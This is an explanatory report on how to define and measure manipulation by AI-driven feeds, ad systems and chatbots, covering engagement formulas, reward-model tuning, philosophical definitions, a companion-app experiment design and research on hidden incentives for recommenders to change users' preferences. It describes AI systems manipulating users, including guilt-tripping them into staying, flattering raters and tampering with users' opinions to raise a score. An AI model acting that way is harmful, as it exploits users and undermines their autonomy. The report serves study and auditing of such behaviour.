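# Measuring manipulation by AI in social media feeds, advertising and chatbots

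## How feeds, advertising and chatbots influence people, and what each earns from it

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, usually without the person noticing. Philosophers have long argued about where it begins, and the question is now also technical, because automated systems choose much of what people read, which advertisements they see and what answers they get when they ask for advice. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that such a system can learn to manipulate even if none of its builders wanted it to. If engineers adjust a system to collect more clicks, watch time or approval, it will drift towards whatever increases them, which sometimes includes manipulation. One of their examples is a video recommender that draws people into a very long series. Viewers keep watching because they have already spent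 hours on it, and the system records the extra viewing as a success.

Suppose a woman scrolling through her social media feed reads an argument about marathon training between two people she does not follow. At lunch, she sees an advertisement for running shoes between two posts. In the evening, she asks a chatbot which shoes would suit a beginner with sore knees, and it recommends two pairs. Software chose the argument, the advertisement and the shoes, and in each case engineers had built or tuned the software to do well on a numerical score.

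### How each system chooses

A feed has far more posts to choose from than anyone could read. X (formerly Twitter) publishes a description of how its "For You" feed narrows them down. The software gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. A single model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways. The software combines these probabilities into a weighted score and ranks the posts by that score.

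A feed's ranking depends heavily on the weight it gives each kind of engagement. Twitter released an earlier version of its code in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* described this as the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. The formula multiplies the probability of each kind of engagement by its weight, then adds up the results. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a file in that release gave a like half the weight of a retweet, a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times the weight.

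Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that our runner will like a photograph of a finish line and a 0.5% chance that she will reply to it. For a post declaring that stretching is useless, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photograph scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 27 = 0.185, and the stretching post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 27 = 0.56. The stretching post scores about three times as high even though she is less likely to like it. A reply has the same weight whether it is grateful or furious.

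Advertising systems combine predictions about users with advertisers' bids. Google's *Auction*, a help page for advertisers, explains that for every search the system finds the advertisements whose keywords match, drops those that target another country or break a policy, and ranks the rest on a combination of the advertiser's bid, the quality of the advertisement and the context of the search. A lower bidder can take a higher position and pay less for it. Meta runs a similar auction on Facebook and Instagram. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* explains that machine learning models estimate how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click, watch or buy. These estimates can draw on past purchases, items the person put in a basket and time spent on product pages, according to Jon Loomer's Pubcast (2025).

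A lower bid can win if the predicted chance of a purchase is high enough. In an invented example, one shoe shop offers $20 for a purchase, and the model gives our runner a 1% chance of buying from it. A second shop offers $10, but the model puts her chance of buying there at 3%. Leaving quality aside, showing her the first advertisement is worth 20 cents on average and showing her the second is worth 30, so she sees the second. The model predicts only whether she will buy, regardless of her reasons.

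A chatbot writes each answer afresh, and its training has two stages, which *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes. In pretraining, a language model learns general patterns of language and much knowledge from a very large body of text. That text includes sales talk and emotional pressure, and Carroll and colleagues note that models seem to learn manipulative habits from it along with persuasive ones. In the second stage, developers tune the model for its job. Typically they show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second system that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For mathematics or programming, an automatic check can supply the score. Human raters, however, reward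 what they approve of as they read, which is usually close to what is accurate and useful but may not be.

Jiang and colleagues, who work at Meta, used the same method to write advertisements, with clicks in place of raters. Their model, AdLlama, suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. For training data, the researchers took texts that advertisers had already tried with the same image and target audience, paired them, and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred. A reward model learned from these pairs, and the language model learned to write text that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for length and for straying too far from its starting point. The researchers say that, in effect, thousands of Facebook users rate each text by clicking or not clicking, though few of those users probably thought of themselves as raters.

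### Who pays, and what the company counts

Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that advertisers supplied $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that an average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in September. That is about $17 in advertising revenue per daily user over three months.

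Meta therefore highlights three figures for investors: daily active people, the number of advertisements shown, and the average price of each. In that same quarter, the number shown rose 10% and the average price rose 14%, as EconoTimes reported in *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Together, these increases account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue. A company can show more advertisements if people come back more often or stay longer, or if it fits more advertisements into the same visit. More clicks and sales help it charge more for each one, although prices also move with competition between advertisers. Advertisers are thus paying for both attention and results. The feed's engagement figures, meaning recorded use such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits, track the attention, and click and purchase rates track the results.

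Chatbot companies started with a different business model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells subscriptions, business products and access for software developers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion. Such a business needs people to find the product good enough to start paying for it and keep paying, so sign-ups, renewals and users' ratings matter most. *OpenAI to Test Ads in ChatGPT for Free and Go Users*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes OpenAI as saying that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

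ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026, and they still bring in a small share of OpenAI's revenue. Ad revenue was running at about $2 billion a year before the holiday season, roughly a twentieth of the company's total, and at $3 billion a year just after the Cyber Monday sales. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) warned that the higher figure might be a holiday peak. Ads give OpenAI a reason to count views, clicks and purchases. Advertisers at first paid each time an ad was shown. By August most campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

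An investigator can use these sources of income to decide where to look first. If a company earns money from attention, its feed may keep people scrolling longer than they would choose to. If it is paid for results, its advertisements may mislead people into clicking or buying. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions has a reason to make the chatbot flatter users, and one that sells advertising in a chatbot has a reason to make it steer users towards whatever serves the company or a sponsor. These incentives do not prove manipulation, because many companies never act on them.

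### Kinds of influence

Most influence is harmless, and a good deal of it is welcome, so the everyday words need some care.

Persuasion is the broadest category and covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion works openly, through reasons and evidence, as when a doctor lays out the trial results for a drug and then recommends it.

Nudging changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option available. Carroll and colleagues cite organ donation forms that register people as donors unless they opt out. Registrations rise sharply because opting out takes effort and most people don't do it.

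Deception gives someone a false belief, as when a dealer winds back a car's odometer. Coercion uses a threat to leave a person with no acceptable alternative. For example, an employer tells a worker to sign a new contract or lose the job, and the worker knows exactly what the employer is doing.

Manipulation means influencing people by exploiting their weak points instead of persuading them honestly with reasons. A friend is manipulating you if, just before asking you for a loan, he casually mentions the night he drove you to hospital.

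These kinds overlap. People often manipulate others by deceiving them. The donor form works through inertia, so some people would call it a beneficial kind of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues treat covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them, as one way to separate manipulation from persuasion. That fits many cases, but you might see what the friend is doing and lend him the money anyway. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, so anyone who runs a test has to choose one first.

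### Reading an experiment

To find out whether a message changed what people did, we need to know what they would have done without it. Suppose an online shop wants to know whether adding a sentence to the page for a running shoe will sell more pairs. The shop's software randomly chooses which version of the page each visitor sees, until 1,000 people have seen it with the sentence and 1,000 without. This is called random assignment, and the visitors who see the old page are the control group. Because only chance determines who sees which page, the two groups end up with similar numbers of keen runners and casual browsers. If one group then buys noticeably more, the sentence is the most likely reason. Comparing this month's sales with last month's would not show whether the sentence worked, since the city marathon may have affected sales in one of those months.

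In the control group 200 people (20%) buy the shoe, and in the other group 240 (24%) do. The effect is 4 percentage points, or a 20% increase in buyers, since 240 is a fifth more than 200. Both figures are correct, but a company describing its own success may well prefer the second, so a reader has to check which one it is using.

A different group of 2,000 visitors would have given a slightly different result, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 percentage points. If the shop repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval narrowly excludes zero, so the sentence probably increases shoe sales, but the shop does not yet know whether the increase is small or large.

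Some outcomes have no natural unit. Say the shop also asks every visitor to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they want the shoe, and the ratings average 50 in the control group and 54 in the other group. Whether four points is a lot depends on how much ratings vary from person to person, which the standard deviation measures. If it is 20, the effect is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 58% of it. Researchers use this unit to compare studies that used different questions and scales.

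### What the business data leave open

The calculation does not depend on what the shop's sentence said. It could have been "This sole lasts about 800 kilometres", which was true, or "Only two pairs left", when the warehouse held four thousand. The sales, the interval and the ratings could be identical in both cases, even though the first sentence is rational persuasion and the second is a lie that hurries people into buying. To tell them apart, somebody has to read the sentence, check whether it is true, and ideally ask the buyers later whether they would have bought the shoes had they known the truth.

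Meta's full-scale test of AdLlama has the same gap. Over ten weeks in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States either to AdLlama or to an earlier model trained to imitate a curated set of advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama got a 6.7% higher click rate. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in a hundred. The 6.7% is a relative increase, so for an advertisement that 3 in 100 viewers click, it adds 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that training on clicks produces wording that gets more clicks. The researchers wanted to know whether the tool improved advertisers' returns, so clicks were a sensible measure.

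The main measures were clicks, views and the number of advertisements that advertisers created. Clearer texts would be expected to raise the click rate, but so would texts that promised more than the product could deliver. The examples used to train the earlier model came from instructions to rewrite existing advertisements, including "make clear" and "empathize". Making an advertisement clearer helps the reader. Empathizing could also help, or it could exploit someone's loneliness, and a count of clicks would not show which had happened.

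X can count a reply without knowing whether the post informed the person or baited them, and a chatbot's answer may get a high rating because it was right or because it was flattering. Business records like these can show, often very precisely, that people were influenced. Whether they were manipulated depends on whether the message was true, what the person understood at the time, and what they would have chosen on reflection, and a company can often be profitable without collecting any of that information.

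## Choosing a definition of manipulation that can be tested

Two people can agree on everything that happened in a conversation with a chatbot and still disagree about whether it manipulated the user. One may care most about whether the user noticed what was going on, and the other about whether the user ended up worse off. Investigators need to choose a definition before they collect data, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose the one that suits their results.

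### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues found that earlier definitions draw on four components, and considered how one might measure each in a machine.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its score in training. If engineers train a feed to maximise viewing over several months, it may have an incentive to change people's tastes, since people with predictable tastes are easier to keep watching. Researchers look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a map of what affects what, and checking whether a path runs from the system's actions, through the person, to its reward. However, a system may have an incentive and never act on it. A half-trained feed, for example, may not find the manipulative strategy that would have scored best. A language model may have learned guilt-tripping from its training text, which an investigator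 who reads only the scoring formula would miss.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* when its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning towards some objective. This lets them tell a pattern from an accident without claiming that the machine has a mind. They add that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. They discuss a proposal by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which counts an action as intended if the system performed it, could have done something else, and had no better option given its goals and its model of the world. An outsider can rarely check the last condition, because a language model's picture of the world is implicit and hard to read. Work by Kenton and others suggests a more practical test, which is to change what an action leads to and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, if an app's guilt-inducing messages no longer kept people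 talking, and the app stopped sending them after further training, it had probably been sending them because they worked.

*Covertness* is hard to measure. An investigator could ask people whether they noticed how the system was trying to change them, but users may be wrong about how the system works, and so may the engineers who built it. The question is also leading, and people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them (acquiescence bias). An investigator could instead test how well users understand the system, on the theory that people who know how it works are harder to influence covertly. But hardly anyone understands a modern recommender, so nearly every feed would count as covert by that measure.

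Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of *harm* by Richens and others, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline, the condition with which the investigator compares the system. For a feed, the baseline could be random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no social media at all. The same feed might look helpful compared with random posts but harmful compared with a month offline. Defining manipulation by harm would also exclude manipulation that benefits people, if such manipulation exists.

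Early preprint versions of the paper combined these components into a one-sentence definition. A system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, and does so intentionally and covertly. The definition does not require harm. The published paper has no such sentence, so anyone who cites "Carroll's definition" should say which version they mean.

The preprints also describe a problem with the words "as though". For any behaviour at all, one can invent a goal that awards one point for that behaviour and zero for everything else, so every system acts as though it were pursuing something. The preprints suggest counting only goals that are simpler to state than the behaviour they explain. For example, a recommender might be just a fixed list of what to show when. If it covertly influences everyone who uses it, in many different settings, the goal "keep people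 watching" is a simpler way to describe its behaviour, and the definition applies. If it influences one person once and otherwise behaves at random, the definition probably doesn't apply. One alarming screenshot is therefore weak evidence under this definition, and an investigator needs to see the same behaviour with many users.

### Why a change of preference is not enough

A simpler approach is to treat any significant change in what people want as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that some researchers have done this. One advantage is that a company's logs already record what people choose from month to month.

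Suppose a survey asks 1,000 users of a feed to rate their interest in running from 0 to 100. The average is 40 in March and 52 in June. On the simple definition, the feed has manipulated them by 12 points. But a similar group, randomly assigned to go without the feed, went from 40 to 50 over the same months, perhaps because the weather improved, so the feed's effect is only 2 points. Those 2 points could come from a sensible plan for beginners or from posts that shame people about their weight, and the ratings would be the same either way. People read a good news feed because it changes their beliefs, so a change alone doesn't prove manipulation.

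The simple definition also misses manipulation that prevents a change. If an app frightens a man out of cancelling his subscription, he remains a subscriber and the log records no change.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. They call an influence covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. The vulnerabilities include mental shortcuts that nearly everyone takes, such as following the crowd, and weaknesses specific to one person. A bank would be exploiting the second kind if it aimed advertisements for high-interest loans at people in desperate need of money.

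This definition gives an investigator something definite to look for, but it fits guilt trips poorly. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) retells a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels terrible and cancels the trip. Most people would call this manipulation, even though she knows exactly what he is doing. In Klenk's online case, a marketing expert about to turn 30 starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to plan on children.

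Susser and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection. They suspect that a person whose guilt-tripping is obvious is usually trying to hide it and failing. They say that once we recognise an influence, we can weigh it along with everything else, so the manipulator has only attempted to manipulate us. Klenk finds this unconvincing because it makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. On their view, a victim who sees through the trick by luck has not been manipulated, and one who could have seen through it but didn't seems partly to blame. He also fears that governments would respond by educating the public and leave the manipulators alone.

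The hidden-influence definition has another drawback for measurement. If a company added a small label explaining that it chose a message to keep people in the app, an investigator using this definition might have to conclude that the company wasn't manipulating people, even if the label made no difference to what they did.

Under Klenk's alternative definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be to do it. Klenk first called this careless influence, but "careless" made people think of laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care, so in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference. Whether the influence is manipulative depends on how the manipulator chose the method. A car dealer may sincerely believe that a customer has good reasons to buy the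 car. He still manipulates her if he talks about how jealous the neighbours will be and would have done so whether or not it revealed any of those reasons.

Klenk's definition applies easily to software, but it is perhaps too broad. Suppose a shop tests two sentences on its website and keeps whichever sells more shoes, regardless of whether it gives customers a good reason to buy. The shop could end up keeping a false claim that only two pairs are left or a true claim about the soles. Read strictly, the definition seems to cover both. Klenk could accept that, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, but an investigator who wants to separate the honest sentence from the lie needs a further criterion. The definition is still useful because investigators can apply it without surveying users, by examining the company's rules for choosing messages, such as whether anyone checks them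 for accuracy before the winner goes live.

Definitions that require a deliberate manipulator are hard to apply to software, because it isn't clear that software does anything deliberately. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson suggest, in Jongepier and Klenk's edited volume *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, that we might speak as if machines could manipulate us even if they don't literally do so. An investigator can also avoid the question by studying the company behind the software. If its staff saw that a message worked by making people feel guilty and decided to keep it, they acted deliberately.

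### Mistakes, pressure and process

Some philosophers define manipulation by what goes wrong in the mind of the person being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) traces one influential version to a 1996 paper by Robert Noggle. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of those standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. Attention falls short when someone dwells on a detail that matters little to the decision.

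It is easy to test whether a message gives people false beliefs. An investigator can show shoppers "Only two pairs left", ask how many pairs they think remain, and compare their answers with the warehouse records. Emotions are harder to test because the investigator would need to say how much fear or guilt is appropriate. Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge influence by the standards of the person exerting it or by an objective standard. For software, an objective standard is usually the only practical choice, because a ranking formula, for example, has no beliefs that an investigator could ask about.

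Nagging can be manipulative without misleading anyone, as when a teenager asks a parent for a new phone forty times. Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) tries to cover both pressure and trickery with one account, and his 2025 book does so by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. The parent buys the phone to get some peace, but still thinks it's a bad idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works this way. If it does, an investigator could detect it by asking people beforehand what they intend to do, and afterwards whether they did something they had judged to be a bad idea.

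Kenton and others wrote a definition for language agents, meaning AI systems that act through text. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, the person's response has to benefit the system, and the definition refers to bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state and repercussions for the person. Kenton and others acknowledge that the definition is broad, and it could cover a novel that makes its readers cry.

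El-Sayed and others (2024) instead define manipulation by its process, as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the person's autonomy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this definition and separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by trying to get round someone's reasoning, so every manipulative attempt involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or choice is bad for the person. A chatbot that falsely warns a woman that her savings will vanish by Friday does her process harm even if she ignores it. If she believes it and moves the money into a bad investment, she suffers outcome harm as well.

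Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm and outcome harm separately. Their proxy for process harm is propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt or fear. Their proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group. They call it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because some of the change may come from good arguments. One practical reason to study the process is that developers can examine a model's behaviour before releasing it, whereas outcomes in the wider world come later. Some laws focus mainly on outcomes and require significant harm, which researchers cannot ethically inflict on volunteers.

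The weak point is the list of cues. Somebody has to choose them, and a cue such as an appeal to guilt isn't manipulative in every context. If a man is about to drive home drunk, a friend who makes him feel guilty is arguably giving him an accurate view of what he is doing.

Several writers doubt that any definition will capture every case. In earlier work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that an action is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage or appeal sufficiently to a person's capacity for reflection. Klenk objects that plenty of harmless influence doesn't appeal to reflection at all. In his 2025 book on a proposed legal right against manipulation, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea, but he thinks an approximate one is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, argues that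 manipulation is a matter of degree, with clear cases at one end and no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence made someone call it manipulative, and whether that feature is a problem. An investigator following this approach would report awareness, false beliefs and harm as separate results, and put less weight on a single yes or no.

### Four hard cases

Some cigarette packets carry photographs of diseased lungs. Smokers already know that smoking causes cancer, so the picture gives them no new information and works by disgust and fear. If manipulation is any influence that bypasses rational argument, the warning is manipulative, which few people accept. Noggle's standard more plausibly implies that it isn't, because strong fear of a deadly disease is fitting. On Klenk's account, it depends on why the health ministry chose the picture. The warning is not manipulative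 if officials cared about showing people a reason to quit and wanted to make a real danger vivid, but it is if they would have printed anything that cut sales. A model judge, a language model that labels messages for fear or guilt, would probably flag the warning whatever the officials' motives, unless it was instructed to check whether the fear was justified.

Organ donation forms that register everyone who doesn't opt out raise a different difficulty, because they seem to do good. Susser and colleagues don't discuss these forms in detail, but they treat nutrition labels as non-manipulative and think that placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, since it works outside people's awareness. A donor default looks more like the cafeteria. Defenders of defaults reply that a form must have one and that any choice will influence people. The Stanford Encyclopedia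 of Philosophy responds that some influence being unavoidable doesn't excuse deliberate influence. Passengers on a crowded train are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't permit a man to shove a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. An investigator whose definition required harm would not count the donor form as manipulation, while one whose definition required only hidden influence probably would, but might add that the benefit justifies it.

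True statements can mislead. To stop a friend from boarding a plane, I could tell her about several real, recent crashes. If I then asked her how likely a crash was, she would probably give too high a figure. On Noggle's account, she would be focusing on the wrong thing and believing something false. An investigator should therefore check what people believe after reading a message, as well as whether its sentences are true.

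People sometimes ask to be influenced. A runner might tell a chatbot to shame her whenever she skips training. This would be persuasion under the definitions in Carroll and colleagues' early preprints, because she knows about the influence and agrees to it. Influence that someone knows about and refuses, but that succeeds anyway, is coercion under the same definitions. That label seems too strong for the father who guilt-trips his daughter, because she could still have gone to New York. The runner, for her part, agreed only to scolding about missed runs. If the chatbot tells her that she'll never finish a marathon without the premium plan, it has gone beyond what she consented to.

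### A companion app that says goodbye

Suppose a man talks to a companion app most evenings. When he types that he is going to bed, the app replies, "Already? I'll miss you when you're gone." Suppose also that the company tried several replies and kept this one because it made conversations longer, that the app's training rewards longer conversations too, and that the app will not actually miss him. Researchers have run experiments on similar messages.

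The verdict depends on what he does next.

| Definition | He stays without noticing the tactic | He notices and stays anyway | He notices and leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional, covert pursuit of an incentive (early preprints) | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Hidden influence that exploits a vulnerability | Yes | Attempt only | Attempt only |
| Influence indifferent to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
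| Influence that induces a mistake | Yes, if he feels misplaced guilt | Yes, if he stays from misplaced guilt or against his better judgement | Attempt only |
| A response that benefits the system (Kenton and others) | Yes, if he feels misplaced guilt | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| A process that subverts honesty or autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes, without outcome harm |
| Too little appeal to reflection (Sunstein's earlier formula) | Probably | Probably | Probably |

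Under the definition in the early preprints, it is unclear whether a message counts as manipulation if the recipient notices what it is doing. He may understand how the message is affecting him without knowing that the company selected it to have that effect, and the definition doesn't specify which of the two he has to know.

Because of this disagreement, investigators can report very different figures from the same data without any of them making an error. Say the app sends this reply to 1,000 people. Three hundred stay without noticing the tactic, 200 notice it and stay, and 500 notice it and leave. Assume that everyone who stays does so because of the message. An investigator who requires hidden influence will report that the app manipulated 300 people, or 30%. One who looks for induced mistakes could report any number up to 500, depending on how many people felt misplaced guilt or acted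 against their better judgement. Under the indifference and process definitions, the figure is 1,000.

Other facts could change the answers. If the man had asked the app to play a devoted friend and enjoys the line as fiction, he has made no mistake and the influence isn't hidden. Klenk's definition would still apply if the company chose the line only to lengthen conversations. If the app replied "Fine, go then" and sulked the next evening, it would also be pressuring him by making it unpleasant to leave.

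### Writing the specification

Before collecting data, the investigator should write her definition as a specification that someone else could follow. She might decide that the companion app manipulates a user if it answers his goodbye by appealing to his guilt or pity, without regard to whether he has any reason to stay. The company's selection records would provide evidence of this indifference. The rest of the specification could read as follows:

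- Attempt: a reply to a goodbye that expresses hurt or loneliness, or blames the user for leaving. Two readers label every reply separately, without knowing which version of the app produced it.
- Outcome: the number of minutes between the goodbye and the end of the conversation, taken from the app's log.
- Baseline: the same app replying "Good night, talk soon". Software assigns users to one version or the other at random.
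- Awareness question: the next day, "Why did you stop when you did?", and only after that, "Was the app trying to keep you talking?"
- Test of harm: the share of users who say the next day that they stayed longer than they wanted to. A share at least 5 percentage points above the baseline counts as harm, provided the confidence interval excludes zero.

Each line involves a choice that could change the result. If the baseline were an app that didn't reply at all, the comparison would mix the effect of guilt with the effect of any friendly answer. Adding a third version that is warm but makes no appeal to guilt, such as "That was fun. Sleep well!", would improve the test further. If people stay just as long after that message as they do after the guilt message, they may just enjoy the company. Akbulut and colleagues took similar care with their control group, whose members read information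 cards that favoured one side, as the chatbot did, so the study didn't compare one-sided arguments with balanced ones.

The investigator asks both groups the awareness question because some people will say yes whichever reply they saw. If 40% of those who saw the guilt-inducing reply say the app was trying to keep them talking, and 25% of those who saw the plain one say the same, the guilt-inducing reply accounts for a difference of only 15 percentage points. The open question comes first so that the awareness question can't influence people's answers to it. This definition doesn't require awareness for a finding of manipulation, but the investigator records it so that readers who prefer the hidden-influence account can calculate their own figure.

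Harm needs its own test because the other results don't establish it. Staying up for another twenty minutes might be the best part of a lonely man's day. A claim that manipulation harmed people by reducing their autonomy needs evidence too, because *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. Under the process definition, she can report process harm as soon as she finds manipulative attempts, provided she doesn't present it as proof that users ended up worse off.

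How broad the definition should be depends on the stakes. Carroll and colleagues favour caution where a mistake would be serious, because missing real manipulation does more harm there. Counting every manipulative attempt, even those that fail, might be justified for a chatbot that gives advice about cancer treatment, but not for a game that prompts players to play another round.

Finally, the specification should state what the investigator will conclude from mixed results. If the app's replies appeal to guilt in 40 of every 100 goodbyes but users leave as promptly as the baseline group, she has found attempts at manipulation that don't work. If conversations grow longer although the readers find no appeals to guilt or pity, she has found another kind of influence, and calling it manipulation would mean changing the definition after seeing the data.

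## Finding out what the system is rewarded for

A feed or a chatbot affects people in more ways than anyone can test, so an investigator who has settled on a definition still has to choose which effects to test. Knowing how the system is scored narrows the choice, because training may push the system towards any change in the user that raises the score. Causal influence diagrams, mentioned earlier, help researchers find such changes.

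### Drawing the path from action to reward

Each diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three kinds of node. A decision node, drawn as a square, represents something the system chooses, such as the next post. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, represents what the system's training maximises, such as clicks. Structure nodes, drawn as circles, represent everything else that matters, including the user's opinions. The arrows can't form a loop, so a feed that chooses a post every minute needs new nodes for each minute.

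A feed might earn a point for every minute the runner from earlier spends on it. A post can then earn points directly, through the minutes she spends reading it, as the designers intended. It can also change her state of mind, which affects how many minutes she spends on the next post. Everitt and colleagues call this second possibility an instrumental control incentive, because changing her is a means of raising the score.

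Their exact definition uses a thought experiment in which the system's choice affects the user's state, but every other effect of that choice is held fixed. If the expected score still changes, and this is true for every strategy that achieves the best possible score, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's state. They prove that a diagram rules out such an incentive exactly when no chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the user's state, to the score. When there is such a chain, the incentive exists only for some values of the quantities involved, and the diagram doesn't contain those values.

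An investigator can easily leave users' opinions out of the diagram by accident. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A diagram built only from recorded clicks can't explain this difference, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add a node for opinions, which the system never observes. Because reading can change opinions, the diagram now shows a path from the recommended articles through the user's opinions to later clicks. An investigator who copies the diagram from a company's database may miss this path, because the database doesn't record opinions.

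### Two posts and two scores

Suppose the feed picks two posts for the runner in one evening. Post A holds her for 10 minutes and leaves her as she was, so the next post also gets 10. Post B holds her for only 8 minutes but leaves her in a state in which the next post gets 15. A system that looks only one step ahead picks A, while a system that plans picks B, because B leads to 23 minutes in total and A to 20.

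Planning systems usually give later rewards less weight than immediate ones by multiplying them by a discount factor between 0 and 1. If that factor is g, post B scores higher than post A when 8 + 15g is greater than 10 + 10g, or when g is above 0.4. An engineer who raised the setting from 0.3 to 0.5 would switch the feed from A to B without changing the data, the posts or the definition of success.

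The arithmetic is the same whether post B frightened her about her knees or explained interval training so well that she wants to read more. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless without one. Somebody therefore has to decide which parts of a person the system should have no incentive to change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls these parts the "delicate state".

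Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made. If the runner as she was at the start of the evening would have given any second post at most 10 minutes, then post B can score no more than 18 and A wins again. To keep the influence of earlier posts out of the prediction, they propose training the separate model on posts offered one at a time. Kasirzadeh and Evans see a drawback, which is that someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would keep getting recommendations meant for the person she used to be.

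### Pressure without planning

A company can truthfully say that its ranking model looks only one step ahead, and its product tests can still favour post B. Suppose it has two versions of the model, neither of which predicts anything beyond the next post. The first gives more weight to minutes and picks A, while the second gives more weight to replies and happens to pick B. The company tries each version on a random group for a whole evening. The first averages 20 minutes and the second 23, so the company releases the second. If the test had stopped after one post, the first would have won by 10 minutes to 8. The length of the test therefore affects how much later minutes count, as a discount factor would.

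*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed the effect in a simple game. In each round a program either cooperates or defects. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers gave future rounds no weight in training, so the program should defect, and when trained alone it almost always learned to. They then trained many copies side by side and at intervals replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the programs often learned to cooperate, even though no program's own training counted future rounds.

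Even without selection, a standard learning method called Q-learning kept cooperating in three of five runs, again with no weight on future rewards. It changed its move so rarely that rounds of cooperation mostly followed each other, which made cooperating look more profitable than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service in which showing an article made readers more interested in its topic. When they selected the best-scoring recommenders, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed sooner and by more. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only in those that were right more than 60% of the time, so a weak system could pass a test that a stronger one would fail. To prevent the extra change, the researchers rotated the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had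 made. This worked in the simple games but not in the news service.

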